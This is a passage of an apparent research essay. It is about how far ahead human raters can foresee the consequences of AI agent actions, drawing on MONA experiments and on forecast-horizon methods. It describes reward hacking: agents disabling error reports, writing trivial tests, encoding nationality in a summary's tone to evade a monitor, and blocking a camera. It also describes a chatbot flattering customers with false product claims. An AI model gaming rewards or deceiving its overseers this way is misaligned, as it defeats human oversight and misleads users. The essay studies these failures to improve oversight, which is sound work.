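# Measuring how far ahead human raters can foresee the consequences of AI actions

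## What a rater's foresight horizon is and why it would be measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Many agents stop before a consequential step and ask a person to allow it. A rater is a person who approves, rejects or scores such an action. A rater's foresight horizon is roughly how far ahead they can foresee the action's consequences. The exact definition borrows some terms from weather forecasting.

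Suppose a coding agent maintains an online shop's software and makes an ordinary request to change the database schema, the layout of the tables and columns that hold the shop's data. The customer table has one column for full names. The agent proposes to split it into separate columns for first and last names, then delete the old column.

Within a minute, the change either goes through or locks the customer table for so long that shoppers cannot pay. Within a day, another team's nightly program, which still reads the old column, either crashes or sends the accountants invoices without names. Three months later, somebody notices that the split garbled the name of every customer with one name or four, and the last backup of the original column expired the week before. The rater's single yes, given on one screen with two buttons, applied to all of these possible effects.

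### Why an approval contains a prediction

Stepwise approval means judging each action when the agent proposes it, before anyone knows its results. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose coding agents work this way by default. They read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but wait for approval before they write elsewhere or submit a computation. The same kind of judgment can also be used to train an agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that defines approval as an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, made without any use of the action's observed results.

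So the rater has to predict what an action will lead to. Filan (2025), interviewing one of MONA's developers, described approval as imagining how an action would play out and then scoring the imagined outcome. If the imagined outcome is wrong, the score is wrong too, and an agent that learns from the score learns the mistake.

A rater may approve an action because it matches the instructions or because it looks easy to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that people care about both. Judging that an action can be undone requires a prediction. In the schema example, the change can be undone on the first day but not after the backup expires. A rater can check whether an action matches the instructions without looking ahead, but that check doesn't establish whether the invoices will have names on them.

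### Scoring a prediction

*Delay* is the time, or the number of later steps, between an action and its consequence. If the agent changes the schema at noon and the nightly program fails at 2 a.m., the delay is 14 hours, or perhaps 60 agent actions. *Task complexity* is the number of interacting parts, branches and feedback loops between the action and the consequence. The locked table involves only the database, while the nameless invoices involve the database, the nightly program and the accountants' software. Delay and complexity often rise together, but not always. A security certificate that expires in 90 days has a long delay and little complexity. A change to how a server retries failed requests can set off a feedback loop that takes a website down in under a minute.

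A *baseline forecast* is the prediction someone could make without looking at the particular action, usually the base rate. If 10 of the last 100 schema changes broke something, the baseline forecast for the next one is a 10% chance that it breaks something.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave meteorologists a way to score such probabilities. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $x_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

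$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A rater who puts the chance of breakage at 20% scores 0.04 if nothing breaks and 0.64 if something does.

The *skill score* compares that error with the baseline's error:

$$\text{SS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}_{\text{rater}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the base rate is 10%, a rater who always answers "10%" gets a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A rater who scores 0.06 on the same changes has a skill of 1 − 0.06/0.09, or about 0.33. Perfect prediction gives a skill of 1, and doing no better than the base rate gives 0.

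The comparison matters a great deal for agents, because most of their actions are harmless. *Forecast verification*, an online reference by meteorologists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill. If one action in a hundred does damage, a rater who approves every request without reading it and always states a risk of zero scores 0.01, which is close to the perfect score of 0.

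*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of 50 changes that a rater gives a 20% chance of breaking something, about 10 should do so. It is a weaker property than it sounds. Someone who answers "10%" to every request is perfectly calibrated and of no use for telling a good change from a bad one. The relation between the two is exact. Group the forecasts by stated probability, with $n_k$ forecasts at the value $x_k$, an observed frequency $\bar{y}_k$ in each group and an overall base rate $\bar{y}$. The Brier score then splits into three terms:

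$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (x_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Resolution is how far the rater's probabilities sort the actions into groups that really do turn out differently. The last term is the Brier score of the base rate itself, so dividing through by it gives

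$$\text{SS} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{calibration error}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

A rater's skill is positive exactly when resolution exceeds calibration error. As the delay grows, a rater can lose that skill in two ways. If they realize that three months is too far ahead to predict, they fall back on the base rate and their skill drops to zero. If they keep giving confident answers, their skill falls below zero, and they would have scored better by ignoring the action and predicting the base rate.

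### The definition, and what it leaves open

The foresight horizon is the longest delay at which a rater's predictions of an action's consequences still beat a stated baseline by a stated margin. With $\text{SS}(d)$ for the skill at delay $d$ and $m$ for the margin,

$$H = \max\{d : \text{SS}(d) \geq m\}$$

This assumes that skill falls steadily with delay, an assumption that the estimators of economists, meteorologists and ecologists treat with more care. (The task-completion time horizon of the evaluation organization METR is a different quantity: it concerns how long a task an AI system can finish.)

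The following invented figures are for one rater who judges many schema changes. The outcome occurs if, by the given delay, the change has broken something a person must repair.

| Delay | Base rate | Baseline's Brier score | Rater's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10% | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| One day | 20% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Three months | 30% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

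This rater's horizon depends on the margin chosen. It is one minute with a margin of 0.3, one day with a margin of 0.1, and at least three months with a margin of 0.02.

The choice of baseline affects the horizon as much as the choice of margin does. Suppose the rater is compared with a slightly more detailed forecast, which still doesn't depend on the particular request but uses separate base rates for changes that delete a column and changes that only add one. If this forecast scores 0.08 at a minute and 0.13 at a day, the rater's skill drops to 0.44 and 0.08, and at the margin of 0.1 the horizon shrinks from a day to a minute. I think most people would agree that the more detailed baseline is fairer if the rater's apparent skill came from knowing that deletions are risky.

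*Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can make forecasters look more skilful than they are. If a study mixes harmless log-reading with column deletions and scores everything against one base rate, any rater who can tell the two apart will appear to have foresight.

A foresight horizon has to be stated for a specific outcome because a rater can foresee some consequences of an action much further ahead than others. A backup with a 90-day limit expires on schedule, so a rater who checks the limit can predict that loss three months ahead. The rater will find it much harder to predict whether anyone will want the old names by then.

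Even with all of that fixed, the answer can vary enormously depending on how a curve is fitted to the data. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav looked for the delay at which forecasts on two public websites become no better than random guessing. For the site PredictionBook, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. Fitting each question separately and averaging gave about 10²¹ years. All three estimates used random guessing as the baseline and a margin of zero. Accuracy across all forecasts hardly changed with delay in these data, so the point where a fitted curve reached the no-skill line depended heavily on the choice of curve. Using a positive margin and not extrapolating past the longest delay tested would avoid much of this problem.

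A rater's horizon also depends on what information and how much time the rater has. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow approval to be based on the agent's own explanation, a prediction market, or thousands of hours of research into an action's possible effects. A horizon measured with those aids is a poor guide to the horizon of a rater who has ten seconds and only a command line to read, and vice versa.

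Measuring the horizon would be useful in practice because people treat approval as a safeguard without knowing which consequences it covers. If raters had some skill at foreseeing consequences a day ahead but none at three months, their approval of the schema change would give some protection against nameless invoices but none against the lost names. Knowing this, the shop could keep the old column for half a year or schedule a second review. The measurement might also help set the *checkpoint interval*, the time or number of actions an agent may take between human reviews. Raters with short foresight also reject good actions whose point they can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and understood its brilliance only after the game.

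### Foreseeing, detecting and judging afterwards

Much of the research on raters concerns abilities other than foresight, such as detecting errors already present in the work. Raters can fail seriously at this, but it doesn't require them to predict anything. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2022 experiment in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an older case in which people watching a video believed that a robot hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it.

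Approval prompts can also test detection rather than foresight. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. In their leading example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. Judging that request correctly depends on knowing what the agent has already done. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe proposals when they saw a short description, and 32.5% when they also saw the exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log of events. The study reports Brier scores for participants' stated confidence, but not for probabilities of consequences a day or a month later.

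Better tools can let raters detect a fair number of consequences they would otherwise have to foresee. For example, if the approval screen listed every program that reads the old name column, a rater could spot the invoice failure rather than having to foresee it. Tools can't do this for a consequence that depends on code nobody has written yet.

The other ability is judging an outcome after it has happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight value, the benefit a person expects from a predicted future, from hindsight value, which draws on simulated outcomes. In its experiment, 200 participants shopped with the help of a chatbot, rated it from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again. The average rating of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers fell from 3.74 to 2.65 after participants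 learned the outcome, and the first rating showed no significant correlation with how well the purchase had served them. For a chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, the average barely changed (3.69 and 3.71), and the first rating did correlate with the benefit.

People gave the second ratings afterwards, so the gap between the two ratings measures how badly their foresight had failed at one short delay. Liang and colleagues did not vary the delay, so their result does not give a horizon. The shopping task was the same for both groups, but whether foresight held up depended on what the chatbot had learned to do. A horizon measured with one agent may therefore not apply to an agent trained on raters' approval.

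The kinds of evidence that bear on raters divide as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Ability it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Simulated training with stepwise approval | Foreseeing, by an artificial stand-in for the rater |
| Horizon estimates in economics, weather and ecology | Foreseeing, largely by formal models |
| Records of human forecasts | Foreseeing events, seldom the effects of one chosen action |
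| Experiments on predicting an intervention's effect | Foreseeing what an action will do |
| Laboratory tasks that vary delay and complexity | Foreseeing, inferred from how well people steer a system |
| Code review records | Detecting, and foreseeing where sound-looking code fails later |
| User studies of agent approval | Detecting |
| Ratings before and after an outcome | Judging afterwards, with foresight at a single delay |

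No published study appears to have measured the horizon directly for people who rate AI agents. That would take a *predict-then-observe protocol*, in which raters record probabilities for the consequences of a proposed action, the action goes ahead, and researchers score the predictions against what has happened after several different delays. Workplace records are a poor substitute at present. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, nobody can trace an error found in March, such as a garbled customer name, to an action approved in December. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind lacks an AI agent, a human rater, a later outcome, or variation in the delay.

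## Theory and simulation of training with short-sighted approval

In experiments with MONA, a language model or a formula supplies the approvals instead of a human rater. The experimenters can therefore make the overseer's predictions of later outcomes wrong by a chosen amount and see what the agent learns, which would be hard to arrange with people. Other evidence is needed to determine how wrong people's predictions actually are.

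### What the agent learns to maximize

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ the action the agent takes there, and $r^I$ the immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent toward the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

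where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The sum covers everything the action makes possible later, and it is what lets an agent learn long plans.

Some of those plans are reward hacks, ways of earning a high reward that the designers would reject if they understood them. Suppose the online shop's owners reward their coding agent for every new feature that draws no error reports within a month. The agent could switch off the program that collects error reports and then ship features full of bugs. Switching off the program earns nothing by itself, but training also credits it with the rewards for the buggy features, so the agent learns to do both. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking because earning the reward takes at least two steps.

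The bluntest remedy is to delete the sum and train on $r^I$ only. The agent then has no reason to switch off the error reports. It also has no reason to back up a column before deleting it, since a backup only pays off later. MONA puts the overseer's forecast, the approval $r^A$, where the sum used to be, and the agent learns to maximize

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Later rewards no longer flow back to earlier actions, so whatever training teaches the agent about the distant future has to come through $r^A$.

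### Why the overseer's foresight limits the agent's

Say that backing up the column costs 0.01 in immediate reward, because it takes time, and saves the shop 0.20 on average three months later. An ordinary agent trained on enough lost columns will learn to make the backup. A MONA agent will learn it only if the overseer scores "back up first" more than 0.01 above "delete now". In general, training favours action $a$ over action $b$ exactly when

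$$r^A(a) - r^A(b) > r^I(b) - r^I(a)$$

If the two actions earn the same today, the agent learns to prefer the one the overseer ranks higher. A loss at three months that the overseer doesn't foresee has no effect on what the agent learns.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a causal diagram of the training process. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing at any later step. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards as well. Because the MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, it gains by making an action look better than it is.

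They also show that if the approval $r^A$ equals the reward that the best possible policy would collect from the next state onward, the one-step agent behaves optimally over the whole task. If $r^A$ instead equals what a human expert would collect by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

Small mistakes can add up, though. Suppose every approval is within $e$ of the ideal value. At worst, the overseer overrates a bad action by $e$ and underrates the best one by $e$, and the agent loses up to $2e$ by choosing the bad one. Over $T$ steps, the loss is at most $2eT$. In a task of 50 steps, errors of 0.01 could lead to a total loss of 1 point.

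The agent can still outperform its overseer in some ways. In Filan's interview, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to think of one, so an agent could learn to propose things he would recognize as good but would never have thought of. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, added that some of the opening moves AI programs introduced look bad until they are played forward about 10 moves, in a game of about 200. An overseer who could look that far ahead might approve them. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments of positions and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. This would be a fairly direct test of how much an overseer's foresight limits an agent.

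### Two tasks with a language model

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks of two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward from the second step also counted toward the first.

In the first task, test-driven development, the agent reads a programming problem and writes ten test cases, then writes a program and earns reward for passing its own tests. A separate copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness but is not told to check whether they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given a sorting problem and wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs, the ordinary agents scored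 higher on their own tests but lower on good tests held back by the researchers.

Filan asked why MONA avoided the trivial tests, since they were correct and should have scored as well as any others. Lindner answered that the rating model probably favored thorough tests somewhat, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. His team had not tried a rater that checked only correctness. MONA's success here may therefore have relied on weak, accidental foresight by the rater, which marked down ten identical tests because they wouldn't be much use later. Lindner thought such a rater was a reasonable model of a human one, and the result suggests that a rater's hunch can be enough to prevent a hack whose first step earns nothing by itself.

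In the other task, the agent summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, and their cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The agent scores 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary.

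Ordinary training produced agents that scored above 0.4 and rarely triggered the monitor. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One agent described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

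In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results looked much the same. The overseer's signal evidently contributed little in this task. The MONA agents were protected because the loan reward never reached the summary, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how much foresight an overseer needs.

### An overseer with adjustable noise

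The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was built to test that question. An agent moves around a grid, usually 4×4, and earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. It loses 0.01 points for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in.

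The grid is small enough for a computer to work out the best honest policy and the exact future value of every position under it. Used as approval, those values amount to a perfect overseer. Farquhar and colleagues then spoiled the overseer's predictions with random noise:

$$r^A = v_{\text{honest}} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \varepsilon^2)$$

The noise has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The highest level they describe in detail is 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. Being one step closer to finishing is worth only about 0.01, so an overseer with this much independent noise in each score would correctly rank two positions one step apart about 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The overseer would correctly rank two positions a full point apart only about 78% of the time.

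They also varied the agent's *optimization horizon* $M$, the number of steps over which it plans from real rewards. In simplified form, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

With $M = 1$ this is MONA, and as $M$ approaches the episode length it becomes close to ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger $M$ also makes the overseer's job easier, because the overseer judges the position reached after several steps and has less of the future left to predict.

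With a perfect overseer, the one-step agent did not block the camera, while agents with longer horizons learned to. As the noise increased, agents with short horizons failed more often and needed a larger $M$ to do the task well. But even with large noise, Farquhar and colleagues found an $M$ at which the agent performed strongly without reward hacking.

This is evidence against the idea that stepwise approval always needs far-sighted raters. Short-sighted approval worked here because the honest plan, pushing one box into the hole, takes fewer steps than the dishonest plan of blocking the camera and pushing two. Some values of $M$ are therefore large enough to reach the honest reward but too small to reach the dishonest one. In a variant where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, the safe horizon got longer as blocking required more boxes.

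Many real tasks probably lack such a gap. Switching off the shop's error reports takes one command, while fixing the bugs may take hundreds. In such a task, any $M$ long enough to make up for a poor overseer would also be long enough for the hack, so good performance would have to come from the overseer's foresight. The researchers could also find the safe $M$ by watching for camera-blocking, because they knew about it in advance. They acknowledge that a designer usually won't know how many steps a hack takes and will have to guess cautiously. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, either. In a small decision problem they give, a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent loses 91.

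Another test removed the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided reward hacking better than an agent whose overseer had noise of 0.9. Removing approval amounts to giving every action the same score, as a rater with no skill does when they fall back on the base rate. This suggests that a very poor overseer can be more dangerous when they rank actions than when they score them all the same.

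### Approval based on outcomes

If predictions are unreliable, one alternative is to run the action forward and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. One group of agents received approval from a language model that read the summary. For the other group, a frozen copy of the model made a loan decision from the summary, and that decision's score became the approval. Both groups still trained one step at a time.

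Reward hacking returned in the second group. The agents learned to slant the summary's tone in a way that the frozen model picked up, and changing an applicant's nationality changed the decisions again. The rollout presumably forecast the loan reward much better than the language model's opinion did, but it did more harm because the reward itself favoured using nationality.

A rater's accurate foresight can therefore be dangerous if it covers only part of the consequences. Filan described a "middle zone" of knowledge, in which an overseer correctly foresees that a trick will pay off but not how. For example, an AI might propose an odd company structure that will be profitable because of something shady, and the overseer might approve it after foreseeing only the profit. An overseer who didn't foresee the profit would have no reason to approve the structure, and one who also foresaw the shady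 means would reject it. Lindner agreed with the logic but thought overseers were unlikely to have such partial knowledge, except when using tools such as prediction markets, where traders bet on the result without caring how it comes about.

I suspect it is more common than that. A rater who asks "will this get the feature working?" is forecasting success and may not think about damage elsewhere. It would matter a lot to the shop if raters could foresee sales a month ahead but broken invoices only an hour ahead.

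Simulated outcomes can also help. When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on simulated customers' ratings from just after the conversation, the customers' true benefit fell below zero, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome raised the benefit above zero.

I don't think the two results conflict. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact that the chatbot's wording can't change, and the customer wanted to know it. In the loan task, the frozen model read the agent's own words, and the score was wrong to begin with. Farquhar and colleagues regard the chatbot's flattery as a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent. They would rather keep outcomes out of approval and deal with single-step hacks by other methods. That seems sensible where nobody trusts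 the outcome measure, but unnecessarily strict where the outcome is a fact the agent can't influence.

### An overseer learned from data

The gridworld's overseer has exact knowledge of the future, which no rater has. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with an overseer that learned from examples. Heath trained two simple statistical classifiers on moves sampled from the gridworld. One estimated the probability that a move led to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it led to a hack, and the difference between them was the approval. Heath also adjusted some of the classifiers to improve their calibration.

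| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an exact overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best calibrated learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never hacked, but it also didn't do the task in about 88% of cases. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

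The low success rate is also hard to interpret. The learned overseer may have had too little foresight, which good calibration wouldn't rule out, because a well-calibrated forecaster can still have no skill. Or the agent may have had too little practice. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the first two rows use data that Farquhar and colleagues released from runs of about a million steps. A fairer comparison would train an agent with the exact overseer for the same 1,536 steps.

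Most of Heath's settings had a single training run, and AI coding agents carried out some of the experiments. The work is an independent preprint that has not been peer reviewed, while the original paper by Farquhar and colleagues appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Heath's work still shows that results obtained with a perfect overseer can't be assumed to hold for a learned one.

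### What random noise leaves out

The gridworld's noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but people's errors may be biased in one direction. Suppose action A is worth 0.6 and action B 0.5. An overseer whose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 ranks them correctly about 76% of the time, and averaging 100 independent scores for each action almost always gives the right order. An overseer who always underrates A by 0.15 gets the order wrong every time, and asking 100 people with the same bias doesn't help. Raters could easily have such a bias against backups, which look like wasted time until somebody needs them.

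The noise also has the same spread whether a box is one push from the hole or ten. A real rater's errors probably grow with delay, which is what a foresight horizon is meant to capture. The simulated overseer's foresight doesn't fail at any particular delay, so a noise level of 0.9 can't be translated into a rater who sees a day ahead but not a month. The simulation could easily be changed to make the noise grow with the number of steps remaining, which would show how large $M$ then has to be. Choosing a training horizon for a real agent would require measuring how human raters' errors grow with delay.

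I think the most serious omission is that an agent can learn to seek out its overseer's mistakes. Some of this happens even when the errors are purely random. If four actions are equally good and the overseer's errors have standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the top-scoring action is overrated by about $1.03\varepsilon$ on average. With 1,000 equally good actions, it is overrated by about $3.2\varepsilon$. The gridworld offers only a few moves at each step, while a language model can propose a huge number of commands and explanations. This selection effect may also be why very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval.

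An agent that writes to its overseer can cause new mistakes in the overseer's judgment as well as find existing ones. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their benefit fell, so their predictions were getting worse in the direction that training rewarded. The gridworld agent, by contrast, cannot persuade its overseer, so the overseer is no easier to fool at the end of training than at the start. Heath lists correlated and adversarial errors as future work.

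## How a forecast horizon is estimated in economics, weather and ecology

Economists, meteorologists and ecologists estimate how far ahead forecasts are useful by plotting a measure of accuracy against delay and finding where it falls to a chosen level. They disagree about which measure to use, where to set the level, and how to tell a little skill from luck. Most of their methods would also work on a rater's predictions, because they need only a list of forecasts and outcomes.

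### Measuring error against the long-run average

Suppose an economist forecasts a country's growth $h$ quarters ahead, over and over. Someone who knows nothing about current conditions could forecast the long-run average every time, and the mean squared error (MSE) of that forecast is simply the variance of growth. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, define *forecast content* as the proportion by which a forecaster reduces this error:

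$$C(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(h)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The *content horizon* is the longest delay at which $C(h)$ is above zero. Galbraith and Tkacz also use stricter thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. When outcomes are coded 0 or 1, forecast content equals a rater's skill score against the base rate.

Using the long-run average as a benchmark works only if that average is stable. GDP rises over time, so its long-run average is a poor forecast, and almost any other forecast appears to have content by comparison. Economists avoid this problem by forecasting growth rates. A study of raters would have the same problem if the agent moved from routine to risky work halfway through.

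Meteorologists use *climatology* as their baseline, meaning the range of weather that past records show for a place and time of year. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, define the skill horizon as the delay at which an ensemble forecast is no longer more skilful than climatology. An ensemble is a set of simulations that start from slightly different estimates of today's weather, and the spread of their results gives a probability for each possible temperature or pressure. To score a whole distribution of this kind, they use the continuous ranked probability score:

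$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the observed value $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will it be at most $z$?", and the integral adds up these scores over all $z$. The same score would suit raters who estimate how many invoices a schema change will spoil, rather than whether it will spoil any.

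In a year of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the average skill horizon for the weather at a single moment and point was 16 to 23 days, longer than the two weeks meteorologists had once taken as the limit. The horizon was considerably longer for averages over a longer period or a wider area. Similarly, a rater might have some skill at predicting whether a schema change will cause trouble at any time in its third month, but none at predicting whether it will do so on a particular day. A rater's horizon therefore depends on the length of the period the question covers as well as on the delay.

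### Testing whether any skill is left

If $C(h)$ comes out at 0.03, that could easily be luck. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed formal tests for this. At each delay, the null hypothesis is that the forecasts are uninformative, meaning that their expected squared error is at least as large as that of the long-run mean $\mu$:

$$H_0:\quad \mathbb{E}\left[(Y_{t+h} - \hat{Y}_{t+h|t})^2\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[(Y_{t+h} - \mu)^2\right]$$

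Here $\hat{Y}_{t+h|t}$ is the forecast someone makes at time $t$ for time $t+h$. The researcher tests the shortest delay first. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the forecasts count as informative at that delay, and the researcher tests the next one. The researcher stops at the first delay where the test fails to reject the null, and the delay before it is the estimated maximum horizon, $h^*$.

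Stopping there makes sense only if skill can't come back at a longer delay. Breitung and Knüppel justify it for rational forecasts, whose errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves. The outcome is then the sum of two uncorrelated parts, the forecast and the error, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome:

$$\text{MSE}(h) = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}(\hat{Y}_h)$$

A rational forecaster who knows less about more distant quarters keeps forecasts for those quarters closer to the average. When they know nothing about a quarter except the average, they forecast the average, and their mean squared error equals the variance of the outcome. Human raters may not behave like this, since an overconfident rater's error can exceed that variance.

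Breitung and Knüppel offer two kinds of test, which can give different results for the same forecaster. An error test compares the mean squared error with the variance of the outcomes. A correlation test regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the slope is positive, meaning that outcomes tend to be higher when forecasts are higher. Someone who always predicts growth two points too high will do badly on the error test and well on the correlation test. In terms of the Brier score's three parts, the error test penalizes poor calibration, while the correlation test mainly measures resolution. A rater who passes only the correlation test knows something about the future, but their probabilities need adjusting before anyone relies on them.

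To see how well the tests work, Breitung and Knüppel generated artificial data for which they knew the true horizon.

| True horizon | Forecasts scored | Error test finds it | Correlation test finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 50 | 62% | 59% |
| 1 period | 100 | 76% | 79% |
| 2 periods | 50 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 periods | 100 | 36% | 21% |

In the two-period data, hardly any predictability remained in the second period, and both tests most often gave a horizon of one period. An older test that economists commonly use to compare forecasts did much worse, giving that horizon in 11% of simulations with 50 forecasts and 20% with 100. In other data, where a little predictability remained at every delay, the first two tests detected it at all four delays checked in only 1% to 3% of simulations.

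An estimated $h^*$ is therefore best read as the longest delay at which the data can demonstrate skill. A one-day horizon estimated from a rater's judgments of 50 actions doesn't show that the rater is guessing about consequences on the second day.

The choice of average also affects the result slightly. The variance in the error test uses the average over the period being scored, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. In their published version, Breitung and Knüppel (2021) add tests against a running average that uses only earlier data. The equivalent baseline for a rater would be the breakage rate among past schema changes, which the rater could in principle have looked up.

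### How far ahead professional forecasters could see

Breitung and Knüppel applied their tests to forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. They used the average forecast for each G7 country and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead. The data ran from 1996 to 2016, with at most 79 forecasts for each delay. The median horizons across countries, in quarters, were as follows.

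| Quantity | Error test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly GDP growth | 1.5 | 2 |
| Year-on-year inflation | 3 | 3 |
| Quarterly growth in private consumption | 0.5 | 3 |
| Quarterly change in short-term interest rates | 2 | 2 |

Breitung and Knüppel conclude that macroeconomic forecasts are barely informative beyond two to four quarters. The error test and the correlation test sometimes gave very different horizons for the same country. For Italian GDP, the horizon was one quarter by the error test and five by the correlation test. Breitung and Knüppel suggest that biased forecasts may explain such gaps. By the error test, forecasts of consumption in Japan and the United Kingdom weren't informative even for the current quarter.

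The results for those two countries leave out periods with large changes in value-added tax, which governments announce well in advance. With these periods included, the horizon for Japanese inflation rose to at least six quarters. Such tax changes are as easy to foresee as the expiry of the shop's backup, and a few of them made forecasters look far-sighted about inflation in general. A study of raters should therefore probably score scheduled consequences separately.

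In *How far ahead can we forecast?*, Isiklar and Lahiri studied earlier forecasts from the same firm and found a much longer horizon of about 18 months, beyond which the forecasts had little value. Their data cover 18 developed countries from 1989 to 2004. Forecasters first predict GDP growth for a calendar year 24 months before it ends and update their prediction every month, which gives 24 delays.

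Most of the gap between 18 months and two to four quarters probably comes from what the forecasters were predicting. Annual growth compares the average level of GDP in one calendar year with the average level in the year before, so it depends partly on quarters that come before the target year. Let $q_1$ to $q_4$ be quarterly growth in 2002 and $q'_1$ to $q'_4$ quarterly growth in 2003. Then growth for 2003 is approximately

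$$g_{2003} \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left(q_2 + 2q_3 + 3q_4 + 4q'_1 + 3q'_2 + 2q'_3 + q'_4\right)$$

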